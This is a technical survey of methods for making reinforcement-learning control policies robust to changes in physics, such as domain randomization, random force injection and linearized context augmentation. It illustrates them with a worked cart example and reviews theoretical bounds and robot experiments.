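# Augmenting training dynamics to make reinforcement-learning policies robust to unmodelled variation

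## Why a policy fails when its environment changes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trying actions and collecting rewards. Researchers have used it to play Go, steer robots and control the plasma in a fusion reactor. Most training happens in simulation because, as Jeen noted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2024), hard problems typically require billions of interactions, which would take hundreds of years to collect in the physical world.

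No simulator matches the world exactly. A controller that performs well in simulation can fail on a machine that is heavier, more slippery or slower to respond than its designers assumed. One remedy is dynamics augmentation, in which engineers train the controller on synthetic experience with varied physics, hoping that the real physics will resemble some of the variants.

### Basic terms and a worked example

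The *state* describes the situation at one time step, and the *action* is what the controller does in that state. The *reward* is a number that scores each step. The *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode (one run from start to finish), often with later rewards counting less. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The *dynamics* are the rule, possibly random, that gives the next state from the current state and action.

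A *replay buffer* stores past transitions (state, action, reward and next state) so that the algorithm can learn from them repeatedly. In *online* reinforcement learning, the policy keeps acting in the environment while it learns. In *offline* reinforcement learning, it learns only from a fixed dataset, usually recorded by another controller, and cannot try actions to check their results.

Take a cart on a straight track. Its state is its velocity v, the action is a force F, and at each step the velocity changes by force divided by mass:

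v′ = v + F/m

The cart starts at rest and should travel at velocity 1. The reward is minus the distance between the new velocity and 1, so a perfect episode has a return of 0. At mass 1 the best policy is F = 1 − v, which reaches the target in one step.

On a cart of mass 1.5, each push from that policy closes only two thirds of the remaining gap, so the velocity goes from 0.67 to 0.89 to 0.96 and gradually approaches 1. The return over ten steps is about −0.5, a modest loss.

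Air drag does more damage. If the mass stays at 1 and drag subtracts a quarter of the current velocity at each step, then v′ = v + F − 0.25v. The first push still brings the cart to a velocity of 1. The policy then applies no force, so the velocity drops to 0.75 and settles at 0.8 after a few small oscillations. The ten-step return is about −1.84. No setting of the simulator's mass reproduces this behaviour, because without drag an unpushed cart keeps its velocity whatever its mass.

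Both losses are avoidable, since F = 1.5(1 − v) is perfect for the heavy cart and F = 1 − 0.75v is perfect under drag. The policy fails because training never favoured either rule.

### Contexts

The standard way to describe a family of related environments is the contextual Markov decision process, which Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor introduced in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (2015). An ordinary Markov decision process bundles the states, the actions, the dynamics, the rewards and the distribution of starting states. The contextual version adds a set C of contexts and a function that assigns to each context c a process of its own:

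M(c) = (S, A, T^c, R^c, ρ^c)

All contexts share the states S and the actions A, but each has its own transition function T^c, reward function R^c and starting distribution ρ^c. For the cart, c is the mass, T^c is the rule v′ = v + F/c, and the reward function is the same for every c. Hallak and colleagues had in mind a website whose visitors behave differently depending on their age, device or location.

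Assuming that the context stays fixed for a whole episode is a simplification. In *Contextual Intelligence*, Biedenkapp gives the example of a robot that steps off a paved path onto grass to let a pedestrian pass, so the friction changes during the episode.

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the same formalism to state the problem of transfer. The aim is to train a policy only on a set of training contexts and obtain a high expected return on a set of test contexts. For the heavy cart, the two sets are {1} and {1.5}. This aim may be impossible to achieve, since it is easy to invent families of environments in which practice in one context is useless in the next. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, call the task impossible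 without enough structure or prior information. Every method therefore depends on some assumption about how the contexts resemble each other.

### Observed, hidden and unmodelled variation

How well a policy can handle a change depends on whether it has any access to the quantity that changed. If the cart carries a scale and the policy receives the mass as an input, then F = m(1 − v) is perfect at every mass. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that a policy that is optimal in every context is guaranteed to exist only if it takes the context as an input. If two contexts share a reachable state in which their best actions differ, a policy that receives only the state must choose the wrong action in at least one of them.

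Access to the context does not always make a policy more robust, though. In *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* (2026), road-surface labels did not necessarily help driving policies trained in an imperfect model of the vehicle. The paper suggests that the labels tied the policies to the model's errors about each surface, while policies without labels had to react to physical feedback such as sideways velocity, and drove more cautiously.

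Without the scale, the policy receives only the velocity, although the simulator still varies the mass. At rest, the right force is 1 for the light cart and 1.5 for the heavy one, but the policy receives the same input for both. Among policies of the form F = k(1 − v), the best compromise across the two masses is k ≈ 1.1, with a return of about −0.11 at mass 1 and −0.36 at mass 1.5. This compromise raises the heavy cart's return but lowers the light cart's. Biedenkapp gives an extreme case in which the rewarded action is 0 in one context and 1 in the other, so no compromise exists.

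Benjamins and colleagues measured how much performance a policy loses when it must handle varied environments without being told how they differ. They used CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole. They sampled 64 pole lengths and trained one general policy on all of them without revealing the length, then trained a specialist policy for each length. The general policy scored at least 30 points lower on average than the specialists and completed around 40% fewer episodes, although specialists could handle most of the lengths individually.

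A policy with memory can recover much of the performance lost when the context is hidden. After one push, the cart's mass can be calculated as F/(v′ − v). A policy that remembers its last step can push with force 1, reach a velocity of 0.67, calculate that the mass is 1.5 and apply exactly the right force next time. Its total return is −0.33, all of it lost on the first step. Many practical methods work the same way but use a recurrent network instead of the formula.

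The same formula fails when the cart has drag, and the successive estimates of its mass are 1, 0, 4 and −12. The formula assumes that only the mass can have changed. The simulator has no parameter for drag, so sampling its parameters will never produce an episode with drag.

"Unmodelled" describes the training environment, not the mathematics. Kirk and colleagues treat the move from simulation to reality as one large contextual process, with some contexts in the simulator and others in the real world. Their formalism can represent drag even though the engineer's code omits it.

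### How much policies lose in practice

Benjamins and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on Pendulum, a task so simple that the field had considered it solved for years, then scaled one quantity at a time to between 0.1 and 2.2 times its usual value. Changing the starting angle or velocity had little effect, but changing gravity, pendulum length, maximum speed or the simulator's time step made the policy fail at some settings. Some of the lost performance may be unavoidable because a few variants are hard or impossible for any policy, so the comparison with specialists on CartPole is more informative.

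The cart's mass of 1.5 is a demanding test by the field's standards. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) varies a simulated walker's mass, inertia, friction and torque from 0.5 to 1.5 times their nominal values, and only 0.8 to 1.2 is within the training range.

Algorithms designed for robustness help, but less so as the changes become more severe. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 algorithms, 14 of them designed for robustness, under 220 altered conditions that included changes to sensing and actuation as well as physics. The robust group scored higher at every level of severity, but its lead shrank from 10.3 points under the mildest changes to 5.1 under the harshest, and both groups' scores fell markedly as severity increased.

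Policies also tend to fail on the kind of change that their data lacked. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) presents an offline method designed to withstand changed dynamics. It still lost 42.1% of its performance under mild changes to the robot's body shape, while two rival methods lost 62.4% and 78.9%. The designers of the offline method attribute its loss to the lack of such changes in the source data.

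Some policies keep working when their environment changes. In *RL-100* (2025), policies that learned partly on physical robots kept an average success rate of 90% across four changed conditions with no retraining. One that had learned to pour nuts succeeded 90% of the time with water. Another pushed a block into place every time on a surface with very different friction. Feedback plausibly explains these results. The heavy cart eventually reaches its target because the policy keeps measuring the velocity and pushing. If a task leaves time for slow corrections, a policy can succeed even when the physics differ considerably from those it was trained on.

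### Dynamics, appearance and adaptation

A different lighting or texture changes what the policy observes but not the transition function, so the cart looks different but moves exactly as before. Researchers have studied this kind of change more than changes in dynamics, partly because altering a simulator's appearance is easier than building one with adjustable physics. Of the 55 test environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 29 varied the observations and 19 varied the dynamics, but only one varied the dynamics alone.

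Robot policies that cope with new visuals and layouts can still degrade markedly when the physics changes. *RoboTwin-Phys* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found this using a benchmark that varies 13 physical attributes. *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that on this benchmark, the success rates of two large pretrained policies fell from 91.8% to 44.2% and from 76.8% to 31.6%. Visual and layout changes alone lowered success by at most 6 percentage points. The test with changed physics also moved the camera and altered the table, so physics may not account for the whole drop.

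Changes in what a policy observes can do more harm than changes in physics. Chen and colleagues tested a vision-based policy on a battery-insertion task, and it kept 95% of its performance under the largest change of gravity but only 33% under the heaviest image blur. They list delay separately, but it acts much like a change in dynamics, because the same command from the same visible state now leads to a different result. Delay reduced their simulated hopping robot's score by about two thirds.

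*Zero-shot transfer* means running the trained policy under new dynamics with no further training. A policy with memory still qualifies if it adjusts within an episode, as the cart's policy did when it inferred the cart's mass. Further training on data from the new environment is often better where it is safe and practical, but falls during training could destroy a robot, and Kirk and colleagues add that in high-stakes uses every update may require a new audit. Even a policy that will keep learning has to perform acceptably when it is first deployed.

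Some methods adapt without retraining the policy. *RoboAda*, by Zhang, Jin and colleagues, describes one that compares the robot's actual motion with its commands and rescales the next commands accordingly. Across five policies and eleven simulated physical changes, average success rose from 27.8% to 62.9%. The paper also argues that training on varied physics in advance cannot handle changes unseen in training. If that is strictly true, dynamics augmentation cannot help with the cart's drag.

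### Where synthetic variation comes from

Much of the work on augmentation relies on a *learned dynamics model*, a network trained on recorded transitions to predict the next state and often the reward. From recordings of the cart at mass 1, such a model would learn something close to v′ = v + F. A *rollout* in the model starts from some state, uses the policy to choose an action, predicts the next state, and repeats from there. This produces a synthetic trajectory without using time on the real machine. Errors in each prediction carry into the next, so long rollouts can drift from the real dynamics.

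A learned model has an advantage over a hand-written simulator because it can capture effects that nobody wrote an equation for, such as drag on the cart it was trained on. But it reproduces only the conditions of the recording, and Jeen warns that its predictions can be badly wrong elsewhere. Policies may also exploit the model's errors. *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* gives this as one possible reason why more expressive models sometimes produced less robust driving policies.

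Faithful copies of experience recorded at mass 1 will not prepare a policy for mass 1.5, so the training data needs varied dynamics. One way to add variation is to randomly perturb a simulator's parameters (domain randomization) or a learned model's predictions (as in Augmented World Models). The other is to train a model on recorded trajectories and use it to generate new ones, ideally with dynamics that differ from the recorded ones in realistic ways.

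With either source, an engineer still has to decide how diverse to make the synthetic dynamics and how much generated data to use alongside the real data. A narrow range of dynamics may miss the real cart, while a very wide one includes carts that could not exist. The engineer also needs to know whether the result holds with a different seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices. When Benjamins and colleagues trained with ten seeds on Pendulum, some runs never reached a meaningful level of performance.

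## When synthetic dynamics cover the real ones

Synthetic experience can prepare a policy for new physics only if some of it resembles the new physics. Ball, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Augmented World Models Facilitate Zero-Shot Dynamics Generalization From a Single Offline Environment*, state this as a condition that should hold for every state s and action a:

inf_z D(P_z(s, a), P\*(s, a)) ≤ ε

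Here z is an augmentation, such as a particular mass. P_z is the dynamics under that augmentation, and P\* is the dynamics at test time. D measures the distance between their predictions of the next state, inf_z is the smallest such distance over all augmentations, and ε is a small tolerance. So for every state and action, at least one augmentation must closely match the test-time dynamics.

### The condition on the cart

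Suppose the real cart has mass 1 and lighter drag than before, so v′ = v + F − 0.1v. The simulator still has no drag and varies only the mass. At velocity 2 with no force, the real cart slows to 1.8, but a simulated cart of any mass stays at 2, so every prediction is off by 0.2. Randomly scaling a learned model's predicted change in velocity fails too, because the predicted change is 0 and scaling leaves it at 0.

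At other steps, changing the mass can reproduce the effect of drag. At velocity 2 with a force of 1, the real cart reaches 2.8, and so does a simulated cart of mass 1.25. If the cart brakes from velocity 2 with a force of −1, the matching mass is 0.83. Drag therefore makes the cart seem heavier when it speeds up and lighter when it brakes, and a simulator that draws one mass per episode never produces both effects in the same episode.

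The condition can hold despite this problem because it allows a different z for each state and action. A real cart follows a single rule for the whole episode, so to reproduce its trajectories, one augmentation has to match its dynamics at every step the policy takes.

### Covering transitions is weaker than covering trajectories

Now suppose the simulator keeps the mass at 1 and adds a new random force between −0.3 and 0.3 at every step. At velocity 2 with no push, a force of −0.2 reproduces the drag exactly. This range covers the drag at any speed up to 3, so the condition holds at all those speeds.

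The real and simulated trajectories still differ. A real cart that coasts for ten steps from velocity 2 slows to 0.70, but the simulated cart ends up that slow in fewer than one episode in a hundred. The simulator would need ten suitable draws in a row to keep every change in velocity within 0.05 of the true one. Each draw has a one-in-six chance of being suitable, so the chance of matching the whole path this closely is one in 60 million. The mismatch grows with time. If the cart holds a velocity of 1 for 100 steps, drag removes 10 units of velocity in total, while the random forces typically add up to less than 2 in either direction.

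Training with this noise does not change the cart's policy. The random force is as likely to help as to hinder, so the best choice is still to aim for the target with F = 1 − v. Under drag, the cart settles at 0.91 and the policy has a ten-step return of −0.83, the same as without augmentation. Memory does not help, because past draws carry no information about the next one.

A random force that stays constant throughout each episode is more useful. A policy with memory can learn to calculate the extra force from its last step and cancel it. Near the target velocity, drag acts almost like a constant force, so this policy also works on the real cart. The velocity goes 1, 0.9, 1.01, 0.99 and then settles at 1, for a return of about −0.12.

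Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, derived a condition on whole trajectories for robots. They started from a simulator's equations of motion and gathered every effect of changed parameters into one term, an extra torque at each joint that depends on the robot's state. Randomizing parameters therefore amounts to drawing one extra-torque function from a family that the simulator's equations fix in advance. They conclude that transfer requires the difference between simulator and reality to belong to that family. This is somewhat too strict, since feedback can compensate for small mismatches, but it explains the cart example. Changing the mass adds a force of F(1/m − 1), which is zero whenever F is 0, so no change of mass can reproduce drag, which adds −0.1v regardless of F.

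They tested the idea by adding springs to the joints of a simulated humanoid that had trained without them, then commanding it to walk at 0.8 metres per second. Of three policies trained with randomized parameters, two collapsed and the third made no progress. Policies trained with random forces averaged 0.06 metres per second. Policies trained with extra torques from a small neural network, whose random weights changed only between episodes, averaged 0.36. Those torques depend on the robot's state, as a spring's do, so some of the training episodes may have resembled the test. The comparison is not entirely even, because without the springs the policies trained with randomized parameters reached only 0.42 metres per second, while those trained with the network's torques reached 0.83.

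### Why data from one context are not enough

The problem is harder for an engineer who has data from only one context. Suppose the cart has a dial c, and all the recordings come from c = 1. The dial might set the mass, so that v′ = v + F/c, or the strength of the motor, so that v′ = v + cF. Both rules reduce to v′ = v + F at c = 1, so they produce identical recordings.

At c = 2 the right force is 2(1 − v) if the dial sets the mass and (1 − v)/2 if it sets the motor strength. A policy that mistakes motor strength for mass pushes the cart from rest to a velocity of 4, and its error then triples at every step. Letting the policy read the dial does not help, and neither does recording more data at c = 1. No algorithm can tell the two cases apart without an assumption about how c affects the dynamics.

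Knowing how the next velocity responds to a small change in the dial setting would settle the question. At c = 1, this derivative is −F if the dial sets the mass and +F if it sets the motor strength. Chapman and colleagues' method assumes that such derivatives are known.

### The context-enhanced Bellman equation

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms learn a *Q-function*, the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits that return into the next reward and everything that follows:

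Q(s, a, c) = E[R^c(s, a, s′) + γQ(s′, a′, c)]

Here a′ is the policy's next action, and the discount factor γ is the number below 1 that makes later rewards count less.

Solving this equation for a new context c requires the dynamics and rewards of that context. Chapman and colleagues replace both with straight-line approximations around the training context c0, and they call the result the *context-enhanced Bellman equation*. When the dynamics are deterministic, the same approximation can turn a recorded transition into a synthetic one. This procedure is *context sample enhancement*. For a shift Δc = c − c0, the formulas are:

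new next state = s′ + ∂_cT · Δc

new reward = r + ∂_cR · Δc + ∂_s′R · ∂_cT · Δc

The derivative ∂_cT is the change in the next state per unit change in context. In the reward formula, the second term is the direct effect of the context on the reward, and the third is its indirect effect through the changed next state. During training, the algorithm takes transitions from the replay buffer, shifts each by a small random Δc, gives the policy the shifted context as an input, and learns as usual. It never runs the environment in the new context.

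A one-dimensional version of a task from the paper shows the arithmetic. The dynamics are s′ = s + a + c and the reward is s′c. Let s + a = 0.5 and c0 = 0.2, so the recorded next state is 0.7 and the reward is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Now shift the context by 0.1:

- The new next state is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, which is exact because the dynamics are linear in c.
- The estimated reward is 0.14 + 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.23.
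- The true reward is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.

The error of 0.01 is the square of the shift. A shift of 0.5 would give an error of 0.25.

Larger shifts can produce impossible physics. For the cart, linearizing v′ = v + F/m around mass 1 gives v′ = v + (2 − m)F. At mass 1.1, the approximation gives the force 0.90 of its original effect, close to the true 0.91. At mass 1.5, it gives 0.5 instead of 0.67. At mass 2, the approximated force has no effect, and above that it accelerates the cart in the wrong direction.

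The method can generate drag from recordings that contain none. If the engineer writes the dynamics as v′ = v + F − dv, with d = 0 in training, the derivative with respect to d is −v. Increasing d by 0.1 at velocity 2 then lowers the next velocity by 0.2, exactly as real drag with that coefficient would. But this works only because the engineer included drag in the equation, which means the drag is no longer unmodelled.

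### How accurate the approximation is

Chapman and colleagues prove that the error in the Q-function shrinks with the square of the distance from the training context. For deterministic dynamics and a fixed policy, the error is at most:

‖c − c0‖² / (1 − γ) × [‖D²R‖ + γ(1 + L)‖D²T‖(‖R‖ + ‖DR‖) / (1 − γ max(1, ‖DT‖(1 + L)))]

D and D² are first and second derivatives, and double bars around R, T or one of their derivatives denote its largest size. L is the greatest rate at which the policy's action changes with its inputs. If the dynamics are linear, D²T is 0 and only the curvature of the reward contributes, as in the worked example.

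The result requires the dynamics and reward to be smooth, which excludes abrupt events such as a foot hitting the ground. The policy must also observe the context, which must stay fixed for the episode, and the derivatives must be available at every transition. A second theorem covers random dynamics under similar conditions. A third shows that if the two Q-functions differ by at most δ for every policy of limited sensitivity, then a policy within ε of the best under the approximation is within 2δ + 2ε of the best in reality.

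The theorem also requires the discount factor to satisfy γ < 1 / ((‖DT‖ + ‖D²T‖‖c − c0‖)(1 + L)). For the cart, ‖DT‖ is at least 1 because velocity carries over from one step to the next, and the policy F = 1 − v has L = 1. The discount factor must therefore be below 0.5, which makes a reward ten steps away count for less than a thousandth of an immediate one. The experiments used discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99. For policies that respond at all strongly to the state, the theorem is of little use at discount factors this high, so the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

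### What the experiments found

The first experiment measured the error on Cliffwalking, a grid on which an agent must reach a goal without falling off a cliff. The context was the probability of slipping. The grid is small enough to solve both Bellman equations exactly, so Chapman and colleagues could plot the true error against the shift in context. On logarithmic axes, the slope was close to 2 for both reward functions they tried, as expected if the error is proportional to the square of the shift.

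For the control tasks, they trained ten policies per method and averaged each policy's return over 64 trajectories. They compared context sample enhancement with ordinary training in one context and with *local domain randomization*, which trains on exact data by running the simulator in slightly different contexts. Both augmented methods used shifts of size 0.1.

On the two-dimensional version of the s′ = s + a + c task, context sample enhancement performed about as well as local domain randomization and far better than ordinary training. Ordinary training was easy to beat because the training context was c = 0, where the reward s′c is 0 whatever the policy does, so it had nothing to learn from.

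The results were mixed when physical quantities changed on a pendulum and a cart-pole:

| Task | Quantity varied | Result for context sample enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Gravity | Better than ordinary training |
| Pendulum | Mass | Similar up to about 1.6; ordinary training best above that |
| Pendulum | Length | All methods similar |
| Cart-pole | Cart mass | All methods similar |
| Cart-pole | Pole mass | Similar, with a slight edge above 1.75 |
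| Cart-pole | Gravity | Worse than ordinary training |
| Cart-pole | Pole length | Slightly better than ordinary training in most contexts; local domain randomization best |

Training on synthetic dynamics has a clear advantage over ordinary training only when the pendulum's gravity changes. It did worse than ordinary training when the cart-pole's gravity changed, but Chapman and colleagues point out that this test went far beyond the training shifts of 0.1. Local domain randomization also did worse there, even though its data were exact, so the linear approximation cannot be the only cause of the poor result.

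Context sample enhancement did better when the goal changed. On the pendulum, it beat ordinary training across different goal torques, and it beat local domain randomization by a wide margin when the goal torque exceeded 0.6. A simulated cheetah trained with it to run at speed 2 kept nearly all its performance at target speeds between 0 and 2, while one trained the ordinary way got worse. Above 2.6, ordinary training was best. On a simulated ant, the method about matched local domain randomization in most directions but did worse for angles between 3.5 and 5 radians. When the ant had to reach a goal position instead, the method at least matched local domain randomization everywhere, and both beat ordinary training.

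The cheetah and ant tasks change only the reward and keep the physics the same. They are evidence that the method can generalize to new goals, but they do not test it under changed dynamics.

### Guarantees for domain randomization

Domain randomization needs no derivatives, because it runs the simulator in each new context. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) examines when domain randomization is enough. It models the simulator as a set of M environments, one of which is exactly the real environment. Each training episode uses an environment drawn uniformly at random, and the policy is not given the environment's identity.

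They make four further assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- Some policy can travel between any two states in at most D steps on average.
- The policy has memory.
- Training finds the policy with the highest average return across the M environments.

The *sim-to-real gap* is how much less return the trained policy earns in the real environment than the best possible policy. Over an episode of H steps, it can be as large as H. Chen and colleagues prove that under their assumptions the gap is at most of the order of D√(M³H log(MH)). This bound grows more slowly than H, so the average loss per step approaches 0 as episodes get longer. If every pair of environments differs clearly in at least one state and action, the gap grows only with powers of log H.

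Part of the proof is an argument about averages. Suppose some policy loses at most C in each of the M environments, for a total loss of at most MC. The trained policy has the best average return, so its total loss cannot be larger. Even if all of that loss falls on the real environment, the gap there is at most MC. Chen and colleagues then construct such a policy, which uses its memory to learn how the current environment behaves.

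Quantities such as mass vary continuously, so the chance of drawing the real value exactly is 0. Here the proof replaces M with 1/p, where p is the probability of drawing an environment close to the real one, and assumes that returns change smoothly nearby. Coverage as Ball and colleagues define it requires only that a close match exists, but this guarantee also requires training to sample close matches often enough. If the real mass is 1.2 and training draws masses evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, a tenth of the draws fall within 0.05 of it. If the range extends to 10.5, only a hundredth do, so the 1/p part of the bound becomes ten times larger.

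Without the smoothness assumption or the limit on travel time, the gap can grow in proportion to H. The limit on travel time matters because a policy may make mistakes while identifying its environment and must be able to recover. A walking robot that cannot stand up after a fall violates this assumption.

The bound is also very loose at realistic sizes. With ten environments, D = 20, and the unstated constant set to 1, it drops below the trivial value of H only when an episode lasts about seven million steps, while training episodes for Cha and colleagues' humanoid lasted at most 2,500 steps. The theory supports using memory and explains why the range of randomization matters, but it does not predict how well a particular robot will perform.

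### Continuous control and the missing case

Most robots choose from a continuous range of forces, but *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) reports that every bound on the sim-to-real gap that its authors know of requires a finite set of actions. Related guarantees exist for linear systems with quadratic costs, where the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and action, plus noise.

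In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) study a method that estimates a linear system from N experiments and then designs a controller by randomizing over the plausible parameters. They prove that the performance lost by not knowing the true system shrinks in proportion to 1/N, the best rate any method can achieve. Designing the controller for the estimate alone, without randomizing, achieves the same rate.

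The benefit of randomization should appear when data are scarce. In one example from Fujinami and colleagues, a state grows by a factor of 1.05 at each step, but the engineer estimates 1.01. The controller designed for the estimate subtracts 0.0424 times the state, so the state still grows by a factor of 1.0076 and the system remains unstable. A controller designed for a range of plausible factors can avoid this. In simulations with 500 seeds, domain randomization stabilized a linear system with fewer experiments than designing for the estimate alone, but Fujinami and colleagues could not prove that it should.

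Other work addresses the assumption that training finds the best policy. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, prove that gradient-based training finds the controller with the lowest average cost over a sample of linear systems, provided the systems do not differ too much. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) presents a different algorithm that lowers the average cost at every step and keeps the systems stable. The paper leaves nonlinear systems to future work.

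Engineers can also use real data to choose the range of randomization. In *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) analyse a method that fits a distribution over simulator parameters to recordings from the real system. They prove that the distribution converges to the true parameters as the amount of data grows, if the recordings contain enough information to identify them. Recordings of a coasting cart would not identify its mass, because mass has no effect on the motion when the force is 0.

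These guarantees for domain randomization all assume that the simulator can represent the real system, so none applies to the cart with drag. Fujinami and colleagues think robustness to systems the simulator can't represent is a key reason domain randomization works in practice, but they leave its theory to future work. Fickinger and colleagues show that in this case, with enough data, their fitting method settles on the parameters that best explain the recordings.

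For the cart, that can lower the return. If every recorded step has velocity 2 and force 1, the best-fitting mass is 1.25, and more recordings of the same kind will not change it. The policy for that mass, F = 1.25(1 − v), overshoots on its first push. Its ten-step return on the real cart is −1.00, compared with −0.83 for the policy that assumed a mass of 1. But it settles slightly closer to the target, at 0.93 instead of 0.91, so it would earn the higher return in a longer episode.

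## Random perturbation of a simulator

Engineers who train a robot's policy in simulation rarely have proof that the simulator covers the real robot's behaviour. They vary the simulation at random and then try the policy on the robot. They can vary the simulator's parameters, such as mass and friction, or leave the parameters alone and apply random forces to the simulated robot.

### Randomizing the parameters

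*Domain randomization* of dynamics works as follows:

1. Set each parameter of the simulator to a baseline value, measured or estimated from the real machine.
2. Choose which parameters to vary and a distribution ρ for them, usually a separate range for each.
3. At the start of each episode, draw a set of parameters μ from ρ and keep it for the whole episode.
4. Run the policy under those dynamics and record what happens.
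5. Update the policy with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm and return to step 3.

The aim is the highest average return over all the draws:

maximize E_μ∼ρ [ E_τ [ Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) ] ]

The inner average is over the trajectories τ that the policy produces under one set of parameters, and the outer average is over the sets.

Different parameters can change on different schedules. *LocoWM* (2026) trains a walking controller in many simulated environments at once. It draws the robot's mass and foot friction once for each environment, at startup, and redraws other quantities at each reset or at regular intervals.

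Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) gave an influential early demonstration in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*. Their robot arm had to push a puck to a random spot on a table. The reward was 0 when the puck was within 7 cm of the target and −1 otherwise. They randomized 95 parameters over wide ranges. For example, the mass of each link of the arm varied from 0.25 to 4 times its default, and joint damping from 0.2 to 20 times.

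They drew masses, damping and friction on a logarithmic scale, so a link was heavier than its default half the time. A uniform draw between 0.25 and 4 times the default would have made it heavier four times out of five. They changed the time between actions, which stood in for delays in the controller, and the noise in the sensor readings at every step instead of every episode.

The policy was a recurrent network that did not receive the parameters as input, but the Q-function could be given them, and was, because it is used only during training. Training took about 100 million simulated steps, or eight hours on a 100-core cluster.

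On the real arm, the recurrent policy succeeded in 25 of 28 trials. A memoryless policy trained with the same randomization succeeded in 8 of 12, and a memoryless policy trained without randomization failed all 10. Peng and colleagues then attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, which reduced its friction and changed how it touched the table. The recurrent policy's success rate stayed at about 0.9, although it had not trained with anything like the packet in simulation.

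They also retrained the policy with one kind of variation removed at a time:

| Variation removed | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|
| None | 0.89 |
| Link masses | 0.64 |
| Puck friction | 0.48 |
| Time between actions | 0.29 |
| Sensor noise | 0.25 |

Each figure is based on 12 to 28 trials, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Still, timing and sensor noise seem to have mattered more than the masses, which an engineer might have thought of first.

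### Random forces

Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, argued that published successes with domain randomization understated the work of choosing the ranges. They tested a simpler alternative, *random force injection*. A physics simulator calculates how a robot accelerates from its equations of motion, and random force injection adds one term to them:

M(q)v̇ + c(q, v) = τ + external forces + f_r

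Here q and v are the positions and velocities of the joints and objects, M is the mass matrix, c collects effects such as gravity, and τ is the torque from the motors. The new term f_r is a random force that the simulator redraws at every time step from a range centred on zero. Masses, friction and all other parameters keep their baseline values. Because the force acts through the equations of motion, the simulated robot still moves in a physically possible way.

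The engineer only has to choose the size of the force for each direction of movement. For the tasks in *Crossing the Gap*, that meant 7 to 13 ranges, compared with 31 to 67 parameters for domain randomization. The effect of a larger force is also easy to predict, while the effect of changing one simulator parameter can depend on all the others.

A fresh random force at every step did not help the cart with drag, because the cart's best rule was the same at every velocity. A neural network, however, has to learn what to do in each region of the state space, and without disturbances it trains mostly on states along its usual path. Valassakis and colleagues give this kind of reason for the method. The forces spread out the states the policy meets in training, so the real robot's states are more likely to be among them.

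### Forces against parameters on a real arm

Valassakis and colleagues compared the methods on a Sawyer arm, which has seven joints, in three tasks:

- *Reaching*: move the tip of the arm to within 1 cm of a point above the table, in 6 seconds.
- *Pushing*: push a puck to within 3 cm of a goal, in 8 seconds.
- *Sliding*: tilt a cardboard plate so that an object slides to within 2.3 cm of a goal without falling off, in 6 seconds.

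They first fitted the simulated arm to the real one by matching its response to a test signal. Next they guessed a range for each parameter, ran a hand-written controller on both arms, and adjusted the ranges until the simulated trajectories varied about as much as the real ones. After training, they allowed themselves up to two more rounds of adjustment. Tuning domain randomization took several days, while tuning the random forces took a few hours and needed no adjustment after training.

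They ran each policy on the real arm seven times per goal. Reaching and pushing had three goals each and sliding had one, so each real-world success rate below comes from 21 runs for reaching and pushing and 7 for sliding. The simulated rates come from the randomized conditions each policy trained in.

| Training | Policy | Reaching, simulated | Reaching, real | Pushing, simulated | Pushing, real | Sliding, real |
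|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | Memoryless | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0 |
| No randomization | With memory | 1.00 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Domain randomization | Memoryless | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Domain randomization | With memory | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Random forces | Memoryless | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Random forces | With memory | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0 |
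| Random forces and sensor noise | Memoryless | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Random forces and sensor noise | With memory | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0 |

Among the memoryless policies, random forces did better than domain randomization on every task. The difference is large in pushing (17 successes against 7) but could be luck in reaching (18 against 13). Part of the difference in pushing arose before the policies were run on the real arm, since the policy trained with domain randomization succeeded only 55% of the time in its own simulator.

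Valassakis and colleagues conclude that random forces worked no worse than domain randomization and were much easier to set up. They did only limited tuning, though, so an engineer with weeks to tune the randomization ranges might get a different result.

Every method did poorly at sliding. The memoryless policy trained with domain randomization never dropped the object but never got it to the goal either. The one trained with random forces dropped it in 57% of runs but was the only policy to succeed, which it did once in seven runs.

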